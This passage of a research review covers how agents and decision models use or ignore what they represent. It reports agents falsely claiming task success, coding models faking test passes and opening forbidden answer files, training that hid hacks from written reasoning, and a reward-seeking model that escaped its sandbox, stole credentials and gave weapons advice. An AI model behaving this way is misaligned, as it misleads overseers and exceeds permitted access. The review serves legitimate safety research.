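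This worked as well as correct labels on school maths problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, it fell somewhat short of correct labels with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and matched them with one of 70 billion. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant, because labels based on popular misconceptions could also have been fairly consistent. The method also helped where people were poor supervisors. In identifying an author's gender from a blog post, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

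The method can only find concepts that the model associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, arbitrarily defining the better poem as the one containing the word "sun". The model could recognise the word, but the method did no better than chance.

In the poem test the intended feature was obscure. The opposite problem arises when another feature is more prominent than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave a model a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, along with a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and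 colleagues suggest that the character's opinion was more prominent to the model.

This experiment comes closer than the others described here to separating the truth from what someone believes without training the model to treat them differently. The methods included probes trained on easy questions with known answers, which is essentially the original plan for the reporter. In another test, the prompt was a question about whether public statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning.

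These tests used an 8-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained and did not reason before answering. A more capable model might do better. In a separate test on detecting malicious computer commands, a probe trained only on number comparisons had an AUROC of 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But overconfidence remained a problem with the larger model. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, no method that worked without correct labels for the task was much less confident about the value judgements than about the maths.

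### What correct labels add

In the more recent *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic researchers Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong test with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents then spent five days searching for better methods and reached 0.97.

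The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score, which someone has to calculate from correct labels. The diamond's owner has no such score for undetectable thefts. The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. One of their top-performing methods improved the result by 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

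Li and Cai prove that some correct labels can be necessary. They describe two worlds in which all the unlabelled data and supervisors' answers are identical. In one, learning from a particular supervisor makes the student more accurate than that supervisor, and in the other, less accurate. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world the student is in. In their setting, a fairly small number of correct labels can be enough to tell, provided that they give information about the directions in which the worlds differ.

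In the diamond example, those would be labels for thefts that people cannot detect, so the outcome depends on what training favours without them. A model is most likely to learn the truth from flawed labels when the mistakes follow no pattern it can learn. Mistakes about the diamond would follow a pattern, because a convincing fake video will fool all its viewers in the same way. A model is also less likely to imitate its supervisor when the supervisor is hard to predict, but a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting people.

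The remaining hope is that pretraining makes the truth more prominent than anyone's opinion of it. It seems to have done so for many of the language tasks, but Burns and colleagues warn that their models had probably seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. Human writing contains far fewer correct accounts of things no person could observe.

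## What happened and what the agent's record says

The owner of the diamond cannot find out whether it is safe, because the camera would not show a theft. An agent that operates a phone or a website usually has better evidence, since the next screen shows whether its last tap worked. It also has a written record of its actions. A language model often bases that record on what an action was meant to do, before anything has checked the result. While actions succeed, the record and the outcome agree, so the record is a good proxy feature for the outcome. They differ when an action fails without an error message.

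In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's next action depends on what happened or on what its record says. They studied decision models, small models that some agents use for routine choices in place of a full language model. A decision model takes in the goal, the record and the current observation, and in a single pass gives a probability to every option on a fixed list, such as stopping or tapping again.

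In one example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. The agent's record lists a tap on the Wi-Fi toggle and then a note that the task was successfully completed, but the current screen shows the toggle as off. The decision model gave stopping a probability of 0.65, so the agent would have declared the task done with the Wi-Fi still off.

### Five versions of one decision

The researchers wrote five versions of each decision, keeping the goal and the rest of the text the same. For the Wi-Fi task they would look like this:

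| Version | Record | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Tapped the toggle | Wi-Fi on |
| Done + claim | Tapped the toggle; "successfully completed" | Wi-Fi on |
| Honest | No tap | Wi-Fi off |
| Logged | Tapped the toggle | Wi-Fi off |
| Logged + claim | Tapped the toggle; "successfully completed" | Wi-Fi off |

The agent should stop only in the first two. Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to stopping. Three differences then measure how much each input matters:

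effect of the screen = *L*(Done) − *L*(Logged),

effect of the logged action = *L*(Logged) − *L*(Honest),

effect of the claim = *L*(Logged + claim) − *L*(Logged).

A difference of 0.7 means that the change roughly doubled the probability.

The experiment covered 1,235 decisions in three domains. The phone decisions used text descriptions of real Android screens from 245 apps. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the model chose whether to move on to the next step. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it chose whether to buy. The researchers constructed the phone failures by pairing the record of an action with the screen from before the action. The results therefore show what the models do after a silent failure, but not how often such failures happen.

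### Which input changes the decision

On phones, logging the tap tripled the probability that one model, decider-4b, would stop (an average effect of 1.10), and adding the claim more than doubled it again (0.80). Actually completing the task, such as turning on the Wi-Fi, raised it by about 5% (an average effect of 0.05 for the screen). Four models were tested in all three domains, and in all 12 combinations of model and domain, either the logged action or the claim had a larger effect than the observation. When a step failed but was recorded as a success, the models still stopped, moved on or bought in 53% to 100% of cases.

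The comparison somewhat favors the record, because the researchers changed the screen only in cases where the action was already logged. If logging a tap raises the probability of stopping to 0.95, a successful screen can add no more than about 0.05 to the log probability. AUROC avoids this ceiling because it depends only on how the model ranks cases, and it supports the same conclusion. Among phone decisions where every action was recorded as successful, decider-4b's probability of stopping separated successful steps from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to guessing.

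The claims in these tests were fixed sentences, but a language model can produce similar ones unprompted. The researchers asked a 9-billion-parameter model to summarise 200 failed phone steps, showed it the screens from before and after each step, and told it to be critical. It reported success in 39% of them. Three decision models declared the task complete in 77% to 94% of cases when given one of these false summaries, and in 26% to 48% when given an honest one.

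Ignoring the record would not be a good rule either, because decider-4b needed it to track its progress. When the researchers deleted the record from the input, the model wrongly marked only 2% of failed phone tasks as complete, down from 78%, but it also failed to stop after 93% of the successful ones. The designers want a model that uses the record to track progress but checks the screen to determine the outcome.

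Larger language models that run whole tasks themselves make similar mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents from eight model families falsely claimed success in about 36% of their failures on customer-service tasks. One reasoning model did so in 79% of its failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Both studies measured what agents reported and did, so they don't show whether the agents had represented the failure and disregarded it or had missed it.

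### What the decision models represented

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes on the decision models' activations to predict whether the last step had worked, and tested them on apps, games and shopping goals that the probes had not seen. Across the three open models, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. The ranges below compare the probes with the models' own outputs and with a simple classifier that worked directly from the text:

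| Domain | Output, success claimed | Probe, success claimed | Probe, all versions | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores came from easy tests. ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens." after a failed action, and WebShop's page shows that the options are unselected, so a model can detect the failure by picking out a few words. The phone screens are the informative test, because the model has to infer failure from a long list of buttons and labels.

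Even on phones, the figures for all five versions slightly overstate the probes' ability. A detector that ignored the screen and checked only whether the action had been logged would identify every Honest case and guess on the rest. Its AUROC would be 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 0.67. This shortcut could not work when every record contained the same claim, and the probes still scored 0.74 to 0.79. The text classifier is also a weak baseline, since it counted words and word pairs on the screen without seeing the goal. The probes outscored it, which suggests that the models had at least partly related the screen to the task.

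Sometimes a model's answers seem not to reflect a distinction it represents only because the cut-off between them is badly placed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe detected the valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.887, and moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe's AUROC should therefore be compared with the AUROC of the model's output, not with the model's accuracy.

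By that standard, decider-4b had different faults in different domains. In ALFWorld, it moved on after 90% of the failures recorded as successes. Its output still ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.96, so a stricter cut-off would have prevented many of these errors. On phones and in WebShop, the AUROC was only 0.51 and 0.54, so no cut-off could have helped much. In both, the information was in the activations but had almost no influence on the choice.

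### Where the record takes over

To locate the loss, the researchers used activation patching on decider-4b, which has 32 layers. One layer at a time, they replaced the activation at the position where the answer is read off with the activation from a paired version, and measured how much of the difference between the two outputs the swap reproduced. Patching before layer 16 had no effect. On phones, patching at layer 24 reproduced 60% of the screen's effect but only 25% of the claim's. In ALFWorld, it reproduced 72% of the observation's effect but only 21% of the claim's. By layer 30, the claim's share had risen to 62% on phones and 46% in ALFWorld. The effects appeared in the same order in a 12-billion-parameter model.

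So the observation's influence reaches the decision by the middle layers or soon after, while much of the record's influence arrives in the last layers. These percentages are shares of each input's own effect, however, and the observation's total effect was small. Patching shows where each influence arrives, but not why the record's is so much larger. The model does start processing the record before the last layers. Deleting the record's tokens from layer 20 onwards changed nothing, apparently because their content had already spread to the tokens after them.

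The researchers let a probe on the middle layers veto an agent's choice to stop, move on or buy. They tested this in running agents while making 20% to 40% of actions fail silently. The veto raised task success from 42.5% to 61.2% in ALFWorld, from 8.5% to 13.5% in WebShop and from 77.2% to 82.4% in a phone simulator. Random vetoes achieved 58.2% in ALFWorld, where retrying was nearly always right, so the probe's readings explain little of the gain there. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the researchers had trained the probe on states recorded from the same agent on other tasks. A probe trained instead on the constructed versions vetoed 95% of purchases in WebShop and cut success to 2.5%.

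### Training a model to go by the screen

If a model already represents the outcome, a little training might be enough to make it use the outcome everywhere. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning decider-4b on the five versions, labelled by whether the step had worked. The same record appeared with both labels, so these were disambiguating examples. This table gives the share of failed steps, recorded as successes, after which the model still committed:

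| Test domain | Before | Trained on phones | Trained on all three, 1,000 examples each | Trained on all three, 2,755 from phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones (unseen apps) | 91% | 47% | 89% | 47% |
| ALFWorld | 90% | 91% | 0% | 0.3% |
| WebShop | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training on phones halved the errors in apps the model had not seen. On phones, the screen's effect rose from 0.02 to 1.34, while the claim's fell from 0.74 to 0.08. But the errors in ALFWorld and WebShop did not fall, although failures there are much easier to detect and the probes had detected them perfectly. The model had learned what failure looks like on a phone, but not to prefer observations to records in general. It could draw the distinction in the other two domains but did not use it there, even after training had taught it to do so on phones.

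Ease of detection did matter once the training included examples from each domain. A thousand examples eliminated the errors in ALFWorld and WebShop, where failure is obvious, but a thousand phone examples in the same mixture barely helped. With 2,755 phone examples, the model did as well on phones as the one trained on phones alone. This resembles the finding on grammar that a model needs less disambiguating evidence when the intended feature is easier to extract.

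The training may also have improved the model's ability. After training, the model's output detected failed phone steps with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a linear probe on the original model, so the training did more than connect the output to information the probe could already extract. The experiment used one model with one random seed, and the researchers did not test the fine-tuned versions in running agents.

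The preference for records existed before the models were trained as decision makers. The general language model underlying decider-4b and Kev-4B already responded much more to the claim than to the screen (0.51 compared with 0.02). This may be because statements in ordinary text that someone has done something are usually true, but the researchers did not trace the cause.

### Larger models

The phone tests included two families of decision models in three sizes each. The number in each name gives the size in billions of parameters, and the AUROCs are for cases where every record claimed success:

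| Model | Effect of screen | Effect of logged action | Effect of claim | Output AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Kev-4B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Kev-9B | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| decider-2b | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| decider-4b | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| decider-12b | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

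Kev-9B is a partial exception to the general pattern. The screen affected it more than either the logged action or the claim alone, but less than the two together. It still declared the task complete after 65% of the failures recorded as successes.

In both families, the models' ability to draw the distinction improved before their use of it did. Between the smallest and middle sizes, the probes improved a great deal and the outputs hardly at all. Between the middle and largest sizes, the probes improved slightly and the outputs caught up somewhat. This is modest evidence that larger models use the distinction more, and that a probe's score alone would not have predicted well when that use would increase. The sample is only six models, and decider-12b comes from a different base model than the two smaller deciders.

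Size made no such difference in Ding and Zhang's *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tested models on stories that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the answer the story supported with at least 96.9% accuracy, while the models' yes-or-no answers were at most 52.5% accurate. The gap nearly vanished when the models chose between two causal directions in a multiple-choice format. The models could evidently use the information, but whether they did depended on the question's format.

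Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked 17 fast decision systems and a reasoning model factual questions about a situation and what to do next. Most wrong actions followed correct answers to the factual questions, and that share was larger for the more accurate systems. The share can rise because better systems misread less often, even if they are no worse at using what they know. Suppose one system makes 20 errors from misreading and 20 from acting wrongly on a correct reading, while a better system makes 5 and 20. The share of errors that follow a correct reading is 50% for the first system and 80% for the second.

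### Missed emergencies and blocked paths

In *Interpretability without actionability*, a study of medical triage, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between what a model represents and what it does. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B a set of 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged to contain a hazard. The model flagged 45.1% of the hazards, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

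Those two numbers measure different things, and subtracting one from the other, as the paper does, exaggerates the gap. A model can rank cases almost perfectly and still flag fewer than half the hazards if its cut-off is too strict. The count of flagged hazards was also too low, because the program that scored the answers looked for phrases like "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better scoring program raised the figure to 72.9%.

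The probe's score also deserves less weight. It already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A detector that could only tell doctor-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The model still missed 27% of the hazards by the better count, but the evidence that it knew about them is weaker than the study's headline figures suggest.

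Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the model's activations. In their best attempt, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed before, but missed 4 of the 65 it had caught. Changing 20 features associated with hazards changed no answers.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the mismatch between information and action directly. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the probability that the agent assigned to each possible state, such as being in a certain square with the key. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is

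max over *b* of E[*g*(state after *b*)] − E[*g*(state after *a*)],

where *a* is the move the agent made, *b* ranges over the four possible moves, *g* is the inferred value, and E averages over the states the agent might be in. Suppose the agent gives 80% probability to one square and 20% to another. If moving up leads to a state worth 1 from the first square and 0 from the second, and moving left does the reverse, then up is worth 0.8 on average and left is worth 0.2. An agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

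The average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The probe's accuracy at reading the agent's position from its activations also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. The agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better even though those beliefs had become less precise, so more precise beliefs about the grid do not explain the improvement.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the agent's values were estimated, and some of the gap may come from errors in those estimates. The fitted values predicted only 45.2% of the agent's moves in new states after reasoning and 29.2% before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the agent walked into a wall, although the model correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. However, the question may have prompted the model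 to work out something it had not considered when choosing its move.

Like the decision models, this agent often changed its choice because of an unsupported claim in its own text. When the researchers added a sentence to its reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct, it switched to that move in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

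### From a decision rule to an objective

The decision models give the clearest evidence of a failure to use information. Changing only the outcome barely changed their choices, even though probes could still detect the outcome inside them. This is a fault in a decision rule, but it does not show that the models' objective is a record of success rather than success itself. A model that had merely learned that "successfully completed" usually comes before stopping would make the same choices in all five versions.

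*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's abilities from how fully it uses them towards a given goal, and infers the abilities from smaller tasks. ALFWorld allows a rough comparison of this kind. When the researchers asked decider-4b directly whether the last step had worked, its answers had a balanced accuracy of 97%, yet it moved on after 90% of the failures that were recorded as successes. It failed to apply an ability to its assigned goal, which is different from pursuing another goal.

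To show that an agent pursues another goal, researchers would have to find it working towards that goal in varied circumstances. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* offers a model for such tests. The researchers rotated and reflected the agent's grid, swapped the starting point with the goal, and found no significant change in the agent's performance. They also checked whether its moves fitted the map that probes recovered from its activations. To test whether an agent pursues the record, an experimenter could offer one action that turns on the Wi-Fi without being logged and another that logs a success without turning it on. An agent that kept choosing the false log, and overcame obstacles to reach it, would be pursuing the record, but none of these studies ran that test.

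Some philosophers and researchers would not consider even that conclusive. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. But the two descriptions of the decision models would still predict different results on the Wi-Fi test, and one could fit much better. Agents that cheat to pass tests are closer to the case that would favour an objective, since they act to produce the sign of success.

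## Solving a task and passing its tests

Developers often train coding agents by running their code through automatic tests and rewarding them if the tests pass. The developers want working software, but the reward depends only on the tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score without accomplishing what the score was meant to measure. A decision model that trusts a false record may only have failed to check the screen, whereas a coding agent that fakes a pass has to work to produce it, and can sometimes say that this is not what the user asked for.

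Hacking doesn't require that understanding. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of the behaviour, describes an early case involving GenProg, a program that evolved code by variation and selection. Asked to sort a list, GenProg returned an empty one, because the checker only tested whether the output was in order. It couldn't represent the difference between sorting a list and emptying it. Hacking by current language models needs another explanation, because they can represent that difference.

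Part of the explanation is the reward itself. Suppose that an agent sometimes attempts a real solution, which passes with probability *q*, and sometimes fakes one, which passes with probability *f*. A pass earns the same reward either way. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each training step multiplies the odds of faking by

e^(*f* − *q*).

If real attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time and fake ones pass 90%, an agent that starts out faking 1% of its attempts will fake more than half of them after eight steps. Better tests reverse this only if they make fake attempts pass less often than real ones.

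In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level earned equal rewards, so training favoured neither goal. When a model is rewarded for passing tests, training can favour the proxy over solving the task. Each fake solution that the tests accept separates the two goals and rewards the wrong one, like the mislabelled questions in the diamond problem. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, draw the related contrast that reward hacking is visible during training, whereas a misgeneralized goal shows up only in new situations.

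### When the specification and the tests conflict

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by frontier models on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites METR as finding that models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by interfering with how their work was scored. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, one of them adapted from RE-Bench. o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. A misunderstanding of what the user wanted does not explain those cases well.

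*EvilGenie* cites a later METR figure for GPT-5 that was much lower, at 18 hacked runs out of 789 (2.3%). A model can score well on most such tasks without hacking, so a low rate may mean only that it seldom had to choose between solving the task and scoring well.

Zhong and colleagues forced that choice by having a language model alter the tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks until the tests contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. Any program that passes that test violates the specification. Each task has a "one-off" version, which changes the expected result of a single test, and a "conflicting" version, which keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy. The set contains 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software,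 and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, although it had been instructed to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. It passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Yet it passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Its ability to tell a specification from a test is unlikely to have differed that much between the two one-off sets.

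The wording of the instructions mattered even more. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest included requests to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. Cheating under that prompt proves little, because the two requests conflict. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under the next prompt, which left out the request to pass the tests. Cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 under the strictest prompt, which included instructions to stop if the tests were flawed and not to shape the code around them.

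GPT-5 could therefore detect the conflict and act on it, but it usually did so only when its instructions spelled out what to do. By default, it followed the tests. It still did better than the bird classifiers, which could not be instructed to ignore the background.

Some of the cheating happened because the agents had no acceptable way to stop. They had a fixed number of turns and received a message each time a submission failed. When the researchers let them end the task by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An agent with a strong objective of passing the tests would have had no reason to ask for a human, so these results suggest that the OpenAI models' preference for passing was fairly weak.

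A few of the passes may also have been honest mistakes. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 said its code was meant to preserve compatibility with older software, and the researchers could not tell whether it had misread the task or made up an excuse. But difficulty does not seem to explain the cheating in general, since models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. This may be because faking a pass in a large program also requires understanding the program.

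### What the agents write about their shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that can also be solved honestly, and records whether agents take them. GPT-5.4 took them in 50.9% or 58.0% of runs, depending on the software that ran the agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1% or 67.0%. A prompt that drew attention to the validity of the work lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 by only 5.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

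A language model then sorted what the agents had written in 681 hacked runs. In 291 of them (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 (16.6%), the agent questioned whether the method was valid and used it anyway. Only this smaller group clearly stated the distinction the designers cared about. An agent that presents a shortcut as a successful strategy has noticed it, but may not have recognised that its user would object.

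*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that such behaviour is mostly deliberate. It quotes reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate moves and then break the rules. Models that hacked once almost always hacked again in the same run, which would be unlikely if the hacks were accidents. Repetition is weaker evidence than the written reasoning, though, since a model that misunderstood the rules would also repeat its mistake.

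*Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found less sign of planning when models misreported their work. Before a false report, the reasoning often contained only a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that did not exist. The researchers consider this weak evidence of a general tendency to produce whatever looks like a good answer. A model with that tendency might fake a passing result without considering the difference between solving the task and passing its tests.

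A model's activations provide evidence that does not depend on what it writes. Meek and colleagues examined 103 long runs by Qwen3.5-27B on tasks from ImpossibleBench and LiveCodeBench, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They compared the activations in sentences where the model was hacking with those in sentences where it declined to hack, for instance by accepting that a test would fail. The two sets of activations had much in common, probably because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts. Subtracting one average from the other removed the shared part and left a direction that separated hacking from declining.

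The researchers then capped the activations along this direction at a threshold. This significantly reduced hacking without a comparable loss of capability, and directions from programming tasks also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language. So something along this direction affected whether the model hacked. But the direction may represent the model's decision to hack rather than its knowledge that a hack differs from a solution, and a model could make that decision without having that knowledge.

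### What else a model learns by hacking

Training a model on flawed programming tests can cause harm beyond programming. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research, in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to hack, but it also began to deceive and sabotage, which the training was not intended to teach. Strict instructions against hacking made the deception and sabotage worse.

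When the model was told during training that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but the habit spread less to other misbehaviour. Researchers call this inoculation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later study of the same effect, used prompts stating that the training run is meant to expose weaknesses in the tests, and that hacking is therefore "considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

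A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests why permission matters. Suppose two descriptions could fit the model's behaviour, "disregards what its developers want" and "follows instructions", and the odds start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that, without permission, a hack is nine times as likely under the first description as under the second. Three hacks then change the odds to 729 to 99, which gives the first description a probability of about 88%. With permission, hacking is equally likely under both descriptions, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 however often the model hacks. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but it may similarly strengthen whatever tendencies in the pretrained model make the rewarded action more likely.

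Zvi Mowshowitz gives a similar explanation in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. He argues that a model can learn how to do something without becoming the kind of model that does it, if training keeps the two sufficiently distinct. He expects the remedy to work on more capable models, but not on sufficiently advanced ones.

On this reading, the lesson that spread was about whether an action was permitted, not about the difference between solving a task and faking a pass. The tests rewarded the same fakes with and without permission, so a model that had learned only to prefer fakes should have behaved the same elsewhere in both cases. The model evidently represented whether faking was permitted, and when it wasn't, training rewarded the model for doing it anyway.

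*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) provides some evidence against a less interesting explanation, that a model trained with any unusual prompt will confine what it learns to that prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming answers that passed the tests without solving the problems. They tried four training prompts that asked for such answers, and with two of them the model became better at writing correct solutions than it had been before training. Four prompts unrelated to hacking worked much worse. The content of the prompt therefore mattered for whether the model learned to hack, but the experiment did not measure whether hacking spread to lying or sabotage.

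In a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward it for doing so. Yet it appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

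Hacker-Opus's behaviour is much closer to a learned objective than anything the decision models did. It pursued a high score through long, varied sequences of actions, overcoming obstacles, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. It stopped misbehaving when there was no score to pursue. It also attacked outside systems after describing them as real, so representing the consequences as real did not restrain it. But everything was simulated, as in the blackmail experiment, and the model's descriptions may not match what it represented.

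This pattern differs from the 2025 study, where hacking spread to sabotage. Different training might explain this, since the earlier model had received hints about hacking beforehand. In both cases, the rewarded behaviour was compatible with several objectives, so the developers could not have told from the reward which one the model would learn. Qi and colleagues also found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. Anthropic likewise reported, after reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misalignment.

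### Penalising the words

Models sometimes write about their shortcuts, and developers might be tempted to penalise them for it. Google estimated the effect of such training from an existing small run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

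If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. So the training did little to reduce even the hacks that the model mentioned. It mostly made the model write less about its hacks and add hacks that it did not mention.

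Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The words "hack" and "shortcut" had been a proxy for hacking, and training against them did not remove the reward for hacking.

Anyone who judged the model's objective by its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, though. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which a model could use a clue only by reasoning about it in writing. An automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model was using the clue. The two findings are compatible because a model can more easily leave out a remark it doesn't need than a step its answer depends on. Most hacks in Google's run also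 remained visible after training, but by the end of the run, reasoning that didn't mention hacking was weaker evidence that the model wasn't hacking than it had been at the start.

### Making the distinction count

Fel and colleagues also trained against a sign of cheating, but they took the sign from a model's activations and checked separately whether the cheating stopped. They penalised runs in which the sign appeared, which limited its expression. Their method for the bird classifiers instead limited reliance, meaning what a decision depends on.

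They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. A separate file held the exact number, and the model had instructions not to open it. A correct solution on attempt *n* earned

0.8 + 0.2/*n*,

and a failure earned nothing, so a model that looked up the target could gain by needing fewer attempts.

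Before training, the model opened the forbidden file in about 15% of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 100% within ten updates, and the model no longer solved any tasks honestly. The reward depended on whether the arithmetic was correct, not on how the model had found the target.

To obtain the internal signal, the researchers used either a linear probe trained to distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones, or the average difference between activations on honest and dishonest solutions to general programming tasks. They took the highest value of the signal in each run and expressed it as *s*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a group of 32 runs. The new reward was

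reward − λ*s*,

with λ no larger than 0.4. Suppose that a model opens the file and solves the puzzle at once, for a reward of 1.0, while an honest run takes two attempts and earns 0.9. Ordinary training favours the cheating run. If that run's signal is one standard deviation above average and the honest run's is one below, the new rewards at full strength are 0.6 and 1.3, so training favours the honest run.

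All versions of this penalty suppressed cheating within about ten updates, and the rate of honest solutions reached 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect, so the gain depended on what the signal measured. Discarding the runs that opened the file worked in only one of three attempts.

The effects carried over to chess puzzles, on which the researchers had not trained the model. Again a forbidden file contained the answer:

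| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden file in chess | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
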